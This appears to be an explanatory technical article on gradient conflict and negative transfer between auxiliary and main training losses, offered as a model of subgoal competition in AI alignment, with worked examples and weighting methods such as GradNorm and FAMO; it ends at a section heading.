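# Gradient Conflict Between Auxiliary and Main Objectives as a Model of Competing Subgoals

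## What does it mean for an auxiliary objective to compete with a main one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them. Engineers first choose a *loss*, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad and low when they are good. The training program then computes the *gradient* of the loss, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each parameter, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step thousands or millions of times. In reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards, the program adjusts the parameters to increase reward instead of reducing a loss, but the procedure is otherwise much the same.

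Many networks train on several losses at once. The *main objective* is the loss or reward whose final value the designers care about. An *auxiliary objective* is an extra one that they add only because they expect it to help the main one. It often does, but sometimes the auxiliary loss falls as intended and the main result is still worse than it would have been without the addition. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, worry about a similar problem called *subgoal competition*, in which a part of a system improves on its own objective in a way that harms the main one. The failure with auxiliary losses, which machine learning researchers can measure, is a natural candidate for a model of subgoal competition. How good a model it is depends a lot on what kind of "part" one has in mind.

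### The joint loss

The usual way to train on a main and an auxiliary objective together is to add them up. In the notation of Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, training minimizes

L_main(θ, φ_main) + λ L_aux(θ, φ_aux).

The *shared parameters* θ are the weights that both objectives change during training. Each objective also has its own parameters, φ_main and φ_aux, typically a small output layer on top of a large shared network. The coefficient λ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts, and when λ = 0, training uses only the main objective. The objectives can compete only over θ, because the auxiliary loss does not depend on φ_main.

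Designers accept this complication because the main objective alone can provide too little information to learn from. An agent that rarely finds a reward, for instance, learns little about which features of its surroundings matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) gave an early demonstration that auxiliary objectives can help. Its agent, which also learned to control the pixels on its screen and to predict upcoming rewards, reached 87% of expert human performance on a set of 3D maze tasks, compared with 54% for the base agent, and learned about ten times faster.

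The most prominent use today is in language models. Their main objective in pretraining is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and *multi-token prediction* adds extra outputs that predict the tokens after that. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. The loss has the form above, with the next-token loss as L_main and the average loss of the extra outputs as L_aux.

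Auxiliary learning is easy to confuse with multi-task learning because the code can be identical. The goal of multi-task learning is high average performance across all the tasks, according to Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. Papers differ on whether auxiliary learning is a kind of multi-task learning. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a special case with one primary task, while Crawshaw's (2020) survey, *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, reserves the term "multi-task learning" for settings that treat each task equally, which excludes main-plus-auxiliary training. Under either definition, the more important difference is in what counts as failure. A team that needs both a depth estimator and an object detector may accept a slightly worse detector for a much better depth estimator. If depth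 estimation is only an auxiliary task for training the detector, that trade is a failure, because, as Du and colleagues put it, an improvement on the auxiliary loss is useful only to the extent that it helps the main task.

### One parameter, two losses

Du and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single parameter θ. The main loss, (θ − 10)², is lowest at θ = 10 and has slope 2(θ − 10). The auxiliary loss, θ², is lowest at θ = 0 and has slope 2θ.

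Suppose training begins at θ = −20, where the slope of the main loss is −60 and the slope of the auxiliary loss is −40. Both losses fall as θ increases, so the auxiliary loss makes the step in the right direction larger. At θ = 5 the slopes are −10 and +10, so increasing θ still lowers the main loss but now raises the auxiliary loss. With λ = 1 the two slopes cancel and training stops, with a main loss of (5 − 10)² = 25. Training on the main loss alone would have brought it to zero.

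The optimizer is working correctly here, since θ = 5 is the exact minimum of the sum the designers chose to minimize. Giving the auxiliary loss a smaller weight λ reduces the damage to the main objective. Training then stops at θ = 10/(1 + λ), where the main loss is 100λ²/(1 + λ)². This is about 0.83 at λ = 0.1, and it stays above zero for any positive λ.

The auxiliary loss can still help early in training. Starting again from −20, with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.01, the joint run has the lower main loss for the first 80 steps, and the run on the main loss alone has the lower one from then on. Keeping the auxiliary loss is therefore better for a run of 50 steps, where the main loss ends at 68 with it and 119 without it, but worse for a run of 500. An auxiliary task can also help early and hurt later in real networks, so Du and colleagues proposed ignoring the auxiliary gradient whenever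 it opposes the main one.

### Gradient conflict and negative transfer

Two gradients over millions of parameters rarely point in exactly the same or opposite directions. The standard measure of their agreement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Yu and colleagues define two gradients as conflicting when this cosine is negative. *Gradient conflict* between a main and an auxiliary objective means that their gradients on the shared parameters have a negative cosine, so a small enough gradient step to reduce the auxiliary loss would raise the main loss.

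Whether two objectives conflict can change from one training step to the next. *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026) adapts a video-generating model with an auxiliary loss for tracking points between frames. Over the last 100 steps of three training runs, the auxiliary gradient conflicted with the main one in 41%, 58% and 53% of updates, yet the average cosine between them was within 0.004 of zero in every run. The average alone would suggest that the objectives were unrelated, because the steps where they helped each other nearly cancelled out the steps where they hindered each other.

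Yu and colleagues also say that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", because training on the averaged gradient still lowers the combined loss. This is a good argument in multi-task learning, where the combined loss is the goal, but it is less reassuring for an auxiliary objective. In the one-parameter example, training lowers the combined loss until it reaches the wrong answer, θ = 5.

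Whether the auxiliary objective did any harm is a question about the finished run. *Negative transfer* means worse performance on the main task after joint training than after training on it alone. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, turn this into a number, the *transfer gain*: performance on the main task after joint training with weight λ, minus performance after training on the main task alone. A gain below zero is negative transfer, and they distinguish two forms of it:

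- *Weak negative transfer*: the gain is below zero at the chosen λ, but some other positive weight may avoid the loss.
- *Strong negative transfer*: the gain is below zero at every positive λ, so no choice of weight helps and the only cure within the joint loss is to drop the auxiliary term.

(Read literally, their definition of the weak form also covers the strong one, but they use the two words for the contrast given here.) Both forms appeared in one image collection, DomainNet, which contains pictures in several styles. When the main task was to classify paintings and the other styles were auxiliary tasks, the gain was positive at small weights and negative at large ones. When the main task was to classify quick sketches, the gain was negative at every weight tested.

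By this standard, the one-parameter example shows strong negative transfer if training runs to the end, but none if training stops after 50 steps. Whether negative transfer occurs therefore depends on the training budget as well as the pair of objectives.

Weak negative transfer has an example that one can solve with pen and paper. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, study a "student" network that learns from the noisy labels of a "teacher" network, with a second output of the same teacher as the auxiliary task. The two losses share a minimum, so a compromise like θ = 5 cannot arise. The auxiliary loss still matters, because it changes how much the student's parameters jitter around that minimum. For linear networks and small learning rates, the main error after joint training, as a fraction of the error after training alone, is

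1 − ρ² λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two tasks. For any nonzero correlation the best weight is λ = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, which lowers the error by at most 17%. At λ = 1 the benefit has vanished. Above 1 the auxiliary loss does harm, and at λ = 2, with perfectly correlated tasks, the error is 67% higher than without it. The case of perfect correlation shows why. A second noisy label averages out some of the noise, but a second loss also makes every step larger, and at high weights the larger steps cost more than the averaging saves. The two expected gradients agree perfectly in that case, so negative transfer does not even require objectives that disagree.

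Whether an auxiliary objective competes with the main one depends on what the designers want the model to do, and therefore on what they measure. Teoh trained models of 1.2 billion parameters with and without multi-token prediction, at λ = 1. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 10.57 without the auxiliary loss and 10.89 with it. This is negative transfer on the main loss, so the objectives competed if the aim was to predict text. But the auxiliary objective helped if the aim was to write programs. After further training on code, the jointly trained model scored 40.9% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 39.0% for the other model, when each had 64 attempts per problem. Results in mathematics were mixed, with a small gain on one test and a small loss on another.

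Harm to the main objective and gradient conflict are separate measurements, and many experiments report only one of them. In *GlucoPRISM* (2026), which concerns pretraining on glucose data, auxiliary objectives at full weight cut the model's score from 65.85 to 60.57, and by more in a larger model. Switching the objectives on also changed some of the regularization (the measures against overfitting), so the comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect. Even if the objectives caused the whole drop, that would establish negative transfer but not gradient conflict, because the experimenters did not record gradient directions.

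### The house and the stairs

Alignment researchers approach the problem by asking how an agent could divide a task among its parts. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski imagine an agent that builds houses and hands the stairs to a sub-agent to make the task manageable. If the sub-agent cares only about stairs, it has no reason to leave room for a kitchen. Garrabrant and Demski therefore want subgoals to "point back" to the main goal, so that the sub-agent cares about stairs only in the context of houses.

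A subgoal has to leave out part of the main goal. If a sub-agent pursued the whole goal of building a house, it would be a second house-builder, and dividing the labour would have gained nothing. But a sub-agent that pursues only its subgoal can act against the parts of the main goal that the subgoal leaves out.

Du and colleagues make the same demand in different terms when they count auxiliary losses only so far as they help the main task. But the joint loss does not contain this condition. With a fixed weight, the term λ L_aux gives the same credit for reducing the auxiliary loss whether or not the main task benefits, so it treats the subgoal as an end in itself. For example, the slope of the auxiliary loss θ² at θ = 5 is +10 wherever the main loss has its minimum.

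### What "subcomponent" can mean

The stair-building part could correspond to quite different things in a trained system, and a result about one of them may not hold for the others.

An auxiliary objective could be a *loss term*, one of the terms added together to form the joint loss. A clear example is load balancing in mixture-of-experts models, language models that contain many subnetworks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Uncorrected, routers tend to use only a small subset of the experts. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes the common remedy, an auxiliary loss that penalizes overreliance on any one expert, and warns that the model's primary task may suffer if such a term dominates. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) attributes the damage to "interference gradients" and takes balancing out of the loss. Instead,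 the training program adds a small bias to each expert's routing score and adjusts it according to that expert's recent load. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, this gave both better balance and better performance than the auxiliary loss. The interference can occur even if nothing inside the model has balance as a goal, because it comes from a term in the loss, which engineers can delete.

It could also be a *component with its own loss*, a separate set of parameters that no other loss updates. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) cut language models into two or four blocks and trained each block to predict tokens by itself. They isolated the blocks with a *stop-gradient*, which passes a block's output to the next block but prevents the next block's loss from changing the lower one. Every version predicted text worse than a model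 with ordinary end-to-end training. At 400 million parameters and four blocks, the loss per token was 0.062 to 0.112 above the baseline of 2.418, depending on the design of the local objective. Gradient conflict as defined above cannot explain this, because no parameter receives gradients from more than one block's loss. The lower blocks receive no gradient from the final output, so nothing trains them to produce output that is useful to the upper blocks.

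The objective could also be a *learned goal*, one that the network has come to pursue internally and that nobody wrote down. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) point out that practitioners control the training loss directly but cannot directly specify the objective of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve something. The stair-seeking sub-agent most resembles this case. Garrabrant and Demski expect the hardest problems here. They think alignment might not be that difficult for subsystems that humans design entirely, or for subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly, but that it gets harder when designers have to search a large space of possible solutions because they do not know how to divide the problem any further.

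The evidence is much stronger for loss terms and for components with their own losses than for learned goals, because explicit losses are easier to manipulate and measure. Engineers can set λ to zero, or let the gradient through a block boundary, then retrain and compare the results. They can also compute the auxiliary loss at any step and, where two objectives share parameters, the cosine between their gradients. A learned goal has no λ to change and no formula to differentiate, so researchers would have to show that it exists and identify it before they could measure whether it competes with the main objective.

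## How does one objective's gradient hold back another?

Each training step replaces the shared parameters θ with θ − ηv. Here v is a direction that the optimizer computes from the gradients, and η, the *learning rate*, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Over a short enough distance a smooth loss is nearly a straight line, so the step changes the main loss by about

−η g_main · v,

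where g_main is the gradient of the main loss. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and it holds for whatever v the optimizer produces.

With plain gradient descent on the main loss alone, v is g_main itself and the change is −η‖g_main‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of g. In joint training v = g_main + λ g_aux, and the change becomes

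−η(‖g_main‖² + λ g_main · g_aux).

The auxiliary objective contributes only the second term in the brackets. If the gradients conflict, that term is negative and cancels some of the progress the main gradient would have made.

If g_main = (1, 0) and g_aux = (−2, 1), their cosine is −2/√5, or about −0.89. With an auxiliary weight of λ = 1, the gradients sum to (−1, 1), and a descent step of size η raises the main loss by about η. The auxiliary loss falls by about 3η, so the combined loss still falls by about 2η. At λ = 0.5 the main loss does not change, and at λ = 0.25 it falls by about η/2, half as much as it would without the auxiliary term.

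When the main and auxiliary gradients conflict, a small training step on their weighted sum raises the main loss only if λ‖g_aux‖ |cos φ| is greater than ‖g_main‖, where λ is the auxiliary weight and φ is the angle between the gradients. Since |cos φ| is at most 1, an auxiliary gradient that is shorter than the main one after weighting can slow the decrease in the main loss but cannot make that loss rise.

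### Unequal sizes and high curvature

The straight-line approximation gets worse as steps get longer. The next term of the Taylor expansion is

(η²/2) vᵀHv,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the main loss. The quantity vᵀHv is large when v is long or when the slope of the loss changes quickly along v, which is what *high curvature* means.

For example, suppose the main loss is x + 2y² and training is at x = y = 0, where the main gradient is (1, 0). Let the auxiliary gradient be (0, 3), at right angles to it. If training follows the sum of the two gradients with learning rate η, then to first order the main loss falls by η and the auxiliary gradient has no effect on it. But the step also moves y by 3η, and because the main loss curves upward in y, this adds 18η². At η = 0.01 the main loss falls by 0.0082 instead of 0.01, and at η = 0.1 it rises by 0.08.

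Yu and colleagues consider gradient conflict harmless on its own and use the second-order term to explain when it does damage. They expect harm when three conditions, which they call the "tragic triad", occur together: the gradients conflict, they differ greatly in size, and the curvature is high. The larger gradient then determines most of the step. High curvature makes the first-order forecast overstate the gain for the objective with the larger gradient and understate the damage to the other.

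They measure the difference in size by the *gradient magnitude similarity*,

Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²),

which is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as they become more unequal. It is 0.75 for the pair (1, 0) and (−2, 1), and 0.20 if one gradient is ten times as long as the other. Φ does not show which gradient is longer, although this matters a great deal when only one of the objectives is the main one.

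They first tested a two-dimensional problem in which each loss is a deep, curved valley and the best joint solution lies where the valleys meet. Adam, a widely used optimizer, reached one valley and stalled at a point where all three conditions held. They then trained a simulated robot arm to reach for a target and to press a button. Curvature was positive and rising over the first 100 iterations. Strong conflict between gradients of unequal size was common until a version of the agent trained on edited gradients began to learn the second task, after which it became less common. This fits the hypothesis, but two robot tasks are a small sample, and the experiment did not vary the three conditions one at a time.

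In *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured gradient conflict in a much larger network, CLIP, which turns images into vectors. They trained it on two losses at once: a contrastive loss, which rewards vectors that distinguish one image from another, and a reconstruction loss, which rewards vectors from which a second model can rebuild the image. The two gradients conflicted in 86.3% of training steps and differed greatly in size in 51.7%, and curvature reached the order of 10⁶. The contrastive loss dominated, and the reconstruction loss failed to converge.

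So all three conditions were present, along with the predicted failure. But the curvature figure of 10⁶ is hard to interpret without a comparable run that went well, because the triad's measure of curvature grows with the square of the gradient's length and so depends on the scale of the losses. Han and colleagues also took the gradients with respect to the image vector, not the shared parameters, so their 86.3% is not directly comparable with conflict rates measured on weights.

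*MTV* (2026) describes a milder case, an image encoder trained on several objectives that include matching images to text and estimating depth. Gradients conflicted in 16% to 24% of batches, depending on the pair of objectives, but one was never more than twice as long as the other, and the average cosines were positive. Adding objectives caused no clear trade-offs, as one would expect if occasional conflict between gradients of similar size is mostly harmless.

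Curvature can also harm an objective when the gradients don't conflict overall, as in the example with gradients at right angles. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.49 after the mathematics stage to 59.90 after question answering and 57.66 after creative writing. Yet when they trained on all four domains at once, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero.

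They split the change in an earlier domain's loss exactly into a first-order part and a curvature part. If δ is the total change that later training makes to the parameters, the loss changes by

g · δ + ½ δᵀH̄δ,

where g is the gradient at the end of the earlier stage and H̄ is a weighted average of the second derivatives along the way. Training on a domain until it converges makes g small, which leaves curvature as a likely source of harm. Consistent with this, the mathematics loss curved 4 to 7 times as sharply along a selected part of the later changes as along comparable random directions. But the near-zero cosine also hid some ordinary conflict, because the gradients opposed each other in some modules of the network and agreed in others. The curvature part therefore need not account for the whole drop.

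One objective's loss doesn't always curve sharply along another objective's gradient, either. *MergeMix* (2026) found that the loss on one text domain consistently curved less along another domain's gradient than along its own. That comparison divides out the length of the gradients, so a long auxiliary gradient could still harm the main objective.

### Slower training or a worse optimum

A step that holds back the main objective may cost only time, or it may be part of a path to a worse final answer. The difference lies in where the joint loss has its minimum. At that point the combined gradient is zero, so

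g_main = −λ g_aux.

The gradient of the joint loss can be zero because both objectives' gradients are zero, so neither changes the parameters. Otherwise, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions (a cosine of −1), and the main loss could still fall if the auxiliary term were removed, but more training on the same joint loss will not help.

The one-parameter example from the previous section ends in this second way, with opposed slopes of −10 and +10. A quadratic loss with slope g and curvature h exceeds its minimum by g²/(2h), here 100/4 = 25. If the main loss were more sharply curved, the same slope would leave a smaller excess, because the minimum would be closer.

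A main loss of ½x² and an auxiliary loss of ½(x + y)² are both zero at x = y = 0. At the starting point x = 1 and y = −3, their gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, −2), with a cosine of −0.71. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, the first step raises the main loss from 0.5 to about 0.6. The cosine remains −0.71 at every later step, yet both losses approach zero. The auxiliary loss slows the main loss's decline, so the main loss takes 72 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value, compared with 22 steps when training on it alone.

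The objectives in this example conflict throughout training but do no lasting harm, so a negative cosine alone cannot distinguish a delay from a worse optimum. Whether the main gradient eventually reaches zero is more informative. Even a delay counts as negative transfer, though, if training stops before the model has caught up.

Gradient conflict has faded during training in some systems and grown in others. *GCond* (Limarenko and Studenikina, 2025) cites earlier work for the view that conflict is especially strong early in training. In *TRINITY* (2026), a system that picks out highlights from videos, the cosines between the gradients of three losses were negative at first and then settled near zero. Han and colleagues instead found that cosines became almost entirely negative as training went on.

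Late in training, the measured cosine between two gradients can be near zero even when the objectives conflict. Training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and near an optimum the noise in that estimate can be much larger than the gradient. Suppose two true gradients of length s are exactly opposed, and each batch adds unrelated noise of length n to each. The measured cosine is then about −s²/(s² + n²), which is only −0.1 when the noise is three times as long as the gradient. Limarenko and Studenikina average gradients over many batches before comparing them, which divides the variance of the noise by the number of batches. In this example, averaging over nine batches would change the measured cosine to −0.5.

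Han and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for lasting conflict. Their image vectors have a fixed length, which they divide into shares for category information, fine detail, and noise. The contrastive loss favours a small share for detail and the reconstruction loss a large one. They conclude that training cannot reduce both losses at once, but under their bounds both can improve as long as there is noise to displace. Once the noise is gone, improving one must worsen the other. This would explain why the conflict grew during training.

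### Limited capacity

Two objectives that don't inherently conflict can still compete if the network is too small to do well on both. A fixed-length vector is one example of this limited capacity.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a linear network of width N, which can represent N features of its input. Each task needs its own features, which don't overlap with any other task's. The paper proves that the network with the lowest joint loss keeps the N features with the highest *utility*, which is the task's weight in the loss times the feature's contribution to the task. In the paper, the weight is the task's frequency in the training data, but λ plays the same role for an auxiliary loss.

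Suppose the main task has features that contribute 5 and 2, the auxiliary task has features that contribute 3 and 1, and λ = 1. A network of width two keeps the features that contribute 5 and 3, so its main loss ends 2 higher than if it had trained on the main task alone. A network of width three also has room for the main task's second feature, so the auxiliary task no longer raises the main loss. Reducing λ below 2/3 would also prevent the increase at width two, because the main task's second feature would then have higher utility than the auxiliary task's first.

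Gradient cosines would not reveal this kind of competition at the end of training, because both gradients are exactly zero at the joint optimum. The main loss is at a saddle point there, where its slope is zero but it curves downward in some direction. Exchanging a little of the auxiliary feature for the missing main one would lower the main loss, but only at second order.

Something similar may have happened in *MoEMB* (2026), which compares embedding models trained on many kinds of task with specialists trained on one. (An embedding model turns an input into a vector for purposes such as search.) The generalists did worse, but conflict between task gradients averaged only 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the paper attributes the gap mainly to capacity. This is an argument by elimination, and it relies on gradients measured at the output embedding, so it could have missed conflict inside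 the network.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, varied the capacity of tiny networks trained on pairs of tasks. Each task was either to copy a bit or to say whether two bits differ. With three hidden neurons, networks trained on two of the harder comparison tasks were right about 87% of the time, and the average cosine over all task pairs was −0.81, the lowest at any width. With seven or more neurons, every network learned both of its tasks perfectly. The conflict generally weakened as the networks grew, but the cosine remained negative even at widths where they fitted the tasks.

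### Does interference shrink as models grow?

*Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (Shaham, Elbayad et al., 2022) was an early systematic test on realistic data. It compared models trained on one language pair with models trained on that pair and several others. It defined interference as the relative increase in test loss on the pair they shared, which amounts to negative transfer if that pair is treated as the main task.

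In one setting, the main language pair had 15 million examples and made up a fifth of the training data. Interference was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters. It was absent at 176 million, and at about 705 million the other languages clearly helped. Once the main pair had plenty of data, the similarity of the languages mattered surprisingly little. Interference depended instead on the size of the model relative to the amount of data. When a model had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on a quarter of the examples, the other languages switched between helping and harming at the same mixture of languages.

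Those models are small by current standards. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended the question to language models in 774 training experiments, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on each language with the formula

L = L_∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text per language. The other symbols are fitted constants. The middle term represents limited capacity, and its exponent φ was 0.11, so four times as many languages make this term about 16% larger. The term itself shrinks as N grows, and the penalty shrinks with it. The exponent ψ was −0.04, which means that the languages also helped each other slightly by reducing the text that each one needs. To serve four times as many languages without making any of them worse, the formula calls for 1.4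 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text.

Later stages of training show a similar pattern. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), adding languages to post-training generally helped or made no difference. The only clear decline was in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), on a task that required calling software tools. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters kept their gains.

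These experiments measure performance, so they don't show whether gradients interfere less in larger models. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found little conflict when pretraining language models with 750 million to 1 billion parameters. Gradient cosines between six languages rarely fell below −0.1, and those between six domains of English text were mostly positive. Huang and colleagues compared sizes directly by inserting examples of a rare artificial task into ordinary training text. On the neurons most important to that task, the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task was 0.10 ± 0.09 in a model with 20 million parameters. At 1 billion parameters it was indistinguishable from zero. The small model's result means that unrelated text kept moving the neurons the rare task relied on, though this isn't conflict in the strict sense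 because the average cosine is positive. The larger models also retained more of what they had learned from one insertion to the next.

Other results give less support for increasing model size as a remedy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that gradients from differently worded prompts interfered about as much in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as in a 1-billion-parameter one. However, the larger model was trained through adapters (small sets of added weights), so its trainable capacity did not grow in proportion to its size.

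A decline attributed to "capacity" can also have several causes. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), a model of fixed size got worse after the first few languages, and more data did not reverse the decline. The experiment could not separate the effects of too few parameters, less exposure to each language, and interference between languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, under its criteria for a good multilingual space, the capacity of the representation space needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of languages. If so, small models may fail more because training does not find a solution that uses the space well than because the space is too small.

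Languages are also a convenient case, because each sentence usually belongs to one language and a large enough network can process the languages separately. But a main and an auxiliary loss may apply to the same decision. In mixture-of-experts models, for example, the load-balancing loss can push tokens away from the expert that suits them best. Adding parameters would not by itself remove that conflict, since the router still has to send each token somewhere.

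## What does weighting the losses settle?

If a larger network doesn't remove a conflict, designers can still change how much each loss counts. *Scalarization* means combining several objectives into one number, usually a weighted sum such as L_main + λ L_aux. It takes little compute because training needs only one combined gradient, however many losses go into the sum, but someone has to choose λ.

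A solution is *Pareto-optimal* if no objective can improve without another getting worse. The *Pareto front* is the set of loss values that such solutions achieve. In the one-parameter example, where the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ², every θ from 0 to 10 is Pareto-optimal. Training on the weighted sum ends at θ = 10/(1 + λ), so each weight selects one point on the front:

| λ | Final θ | Main loss | Auxiliary loss |
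|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.09 | 0.83 | 82.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 82.6 | 0.83 |

All four rows are Pareto-optimal, so designers need another criterion to choose between them. If they care only about the main loss, they would choose the first row.

### The cost of a fixed weight

In this example, the lasting cost of a small weight is small: less than 0.01 at λ = 0.01. More generally, if the main loss curves upward in every direction around its minimum, a small fixed weight raises the final main loss by about

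(λ²/2) g_auxᵀ H⁻¹ g_aux,

where g_aux is the auxiliary gradient at that minimum and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the main loss. The cost grows with the square of λ, while the benefit of an auxiliary loss can grow in proportion to λ, as it does in the noisy-label formula of Milanesio and colleagues. A small positive weight can therefore pay off even when a large one does harm.

Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models shows the same trade-off. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the common form of the auxiliary loss for n experts as

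L_aux = n Σ f_i P_i,

where f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i and P_i is the average probability that the router assigns to it. The gradient pushes probability away from the busiest experts.

*Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) reports varying this loss's weight while further pretraining OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.8 reduced a measure of imbalance from 4.43 to 0.60, but perplexity rose from 7.21 to 7.77, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.49 to 0.42. A weight of 0.08 achieved about half that reduction in imbalance and raised perplexity by only 0.11, but the MMLU score still fell to 0.46.

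Much smaller weights can leave the main loss almost unchanged. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), balancing weights of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ changed the language-modelling loss by at most 0.003, while the score on a long-context retrieval test rose from 10.89 to between 12.79 and 15.52. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) also settled on about 10⁻³, after finding that lower weights left the experts unbalanced and that a weight of 1 gave the worst text prediction.

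Good weights can also turn negative transfer into a gain. In *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) trained one network to label the pixels of street scenes, separate individual objects and estimate depth. Pixel labelling scored 59.4% when they trained on it alone, 50.1% when they weighted all three losses equally, and 62.8% when they used weights of 0.89, 0.01 and 0.1. If pixel labelling is the main task, the drop under equal weights is weak negative transfer.

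Finding such weights by trial and error takes many training runs when there are many losses. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, count 36 ways to divide the weight among three tasks in steps of 0.1. Trying each with three learning rates took 108 runs, and only three of them beat single-task training. For more tasks or domains, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, search with population-based training, which adjusts the weights across a group of models while they train. The search is much easier with a single auxiliary objective, because there is only one λ to vary.

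### Three automatic schemes

Because searching for weights takes so much compute, researchers developed methods that set them during training. Three well-known examples are uncertainty weighting, GradNorm and FAMO, each designed to balance the tasks in a different way.

**Uncertainty weighting** comes from a statistical model. Kendall and colleagues treat each label as the network's output plus random noise with standard deviation σ_i, which the training program learns along with the network. For two squared losses, maximizing the likelihood of the labels means minimizing

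L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/(2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂.

A task with noisy labels gets a large σ and therefore a small weight, and the logarithms stop σ from growing without limit. Setting the derivative with respect to σ_i to zero gives σ_i² = L_i, so the optimal weight is 1/(2L_i). Every weighted loss then equals ½, and a 1% reduction in one loss counts as much as a 1% reduction in another.

Kirchdorfer and colleagues compute this optimum directly, because learned values of σ can adapt slowly. In one of their runs, the weights took about a quarter of the training time to recover from a poor starting value. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) points out that any constant factor on a task's loss cancels out at the optimum, since a loss ten times as large gets a tenth of the weight. This is convenient when one loss is in metres and another in millimetres. But the scheme also cancels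 a factor of 0.1 that designers put on the auxiliary loss because it matters less.

**GradNorm**, which Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, introduced, tries to make tasks train at similar speeds. It works as follows:

1. Divide each loss by its initial value, then divide the result by the average over all tasks. This gives r_i, which is above 1 for a task that is behind.
2. Measure G_i, the length of the gradient of the weighted loss w_i L_i, usually on the last shared layer.
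3. Adjust the weights to reduce Σ |G_i − Ḡ r_i^α|, where Ḡ is the average of the G_i. The exponent α controls how strongly the method favours tasks that are behind.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

GradNorm did well when every task mattered. On a dataset of indoor scenes, it beat the best of 100 networks with random fixed loss weights after the same 15,000 steps. But on a dataset of faces, the network got stuck predicting the most common answer for two tasks, detecting glasses and classifying head pose. Chen and colleagues note that GradNorm tends to keep increasing the weights of such tasks. This is the wrong response for an auxiliary objective, because designers would probably want to drop a task that the network cannot learn.

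*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether most of a language model should receive as large a gradient from load balancing as from predicting text, when researchers usually judge the model only on how well it predicts text.

**FAMO**, from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *FAMO*, aims for equal relative improvement. At each step it looks for the direction d that maximizes

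min_i (∇log L_i · d) − ½‖d‖²,

so that the loss which improves least improves as much as possible. The solution is a weighted average of the gradients of the log losses, with the weights that make this average as short as possible. If all the weights are positive, all the losses fall at the same relative rate. An exact solution needs a separate gradient for every task, so FAMO approximates it by watching how much each log loss changes and shifting weight towards the tasks that improve more slowly. This takes about as long as training on a plain sum.

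Liu and colleagues tested FAMO on predicting 11 properties of molecules. On average, results were 177.6% worse with a plain sum of the losses than with separate networks, and 58.5% worse with FAMO. But FAMO did worse than the plain sum at predicting the energy of the highest occupied molecular orbital, where the error was 60.6 with a separate network, 73.6 with the plain sum and 94.0 with FAMO. If that property were the main objective and the other ten were auxiliary, FAMO would have more than doubled the harm from adding the auxiliary objectives.

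### Why equal progress is the wrong target

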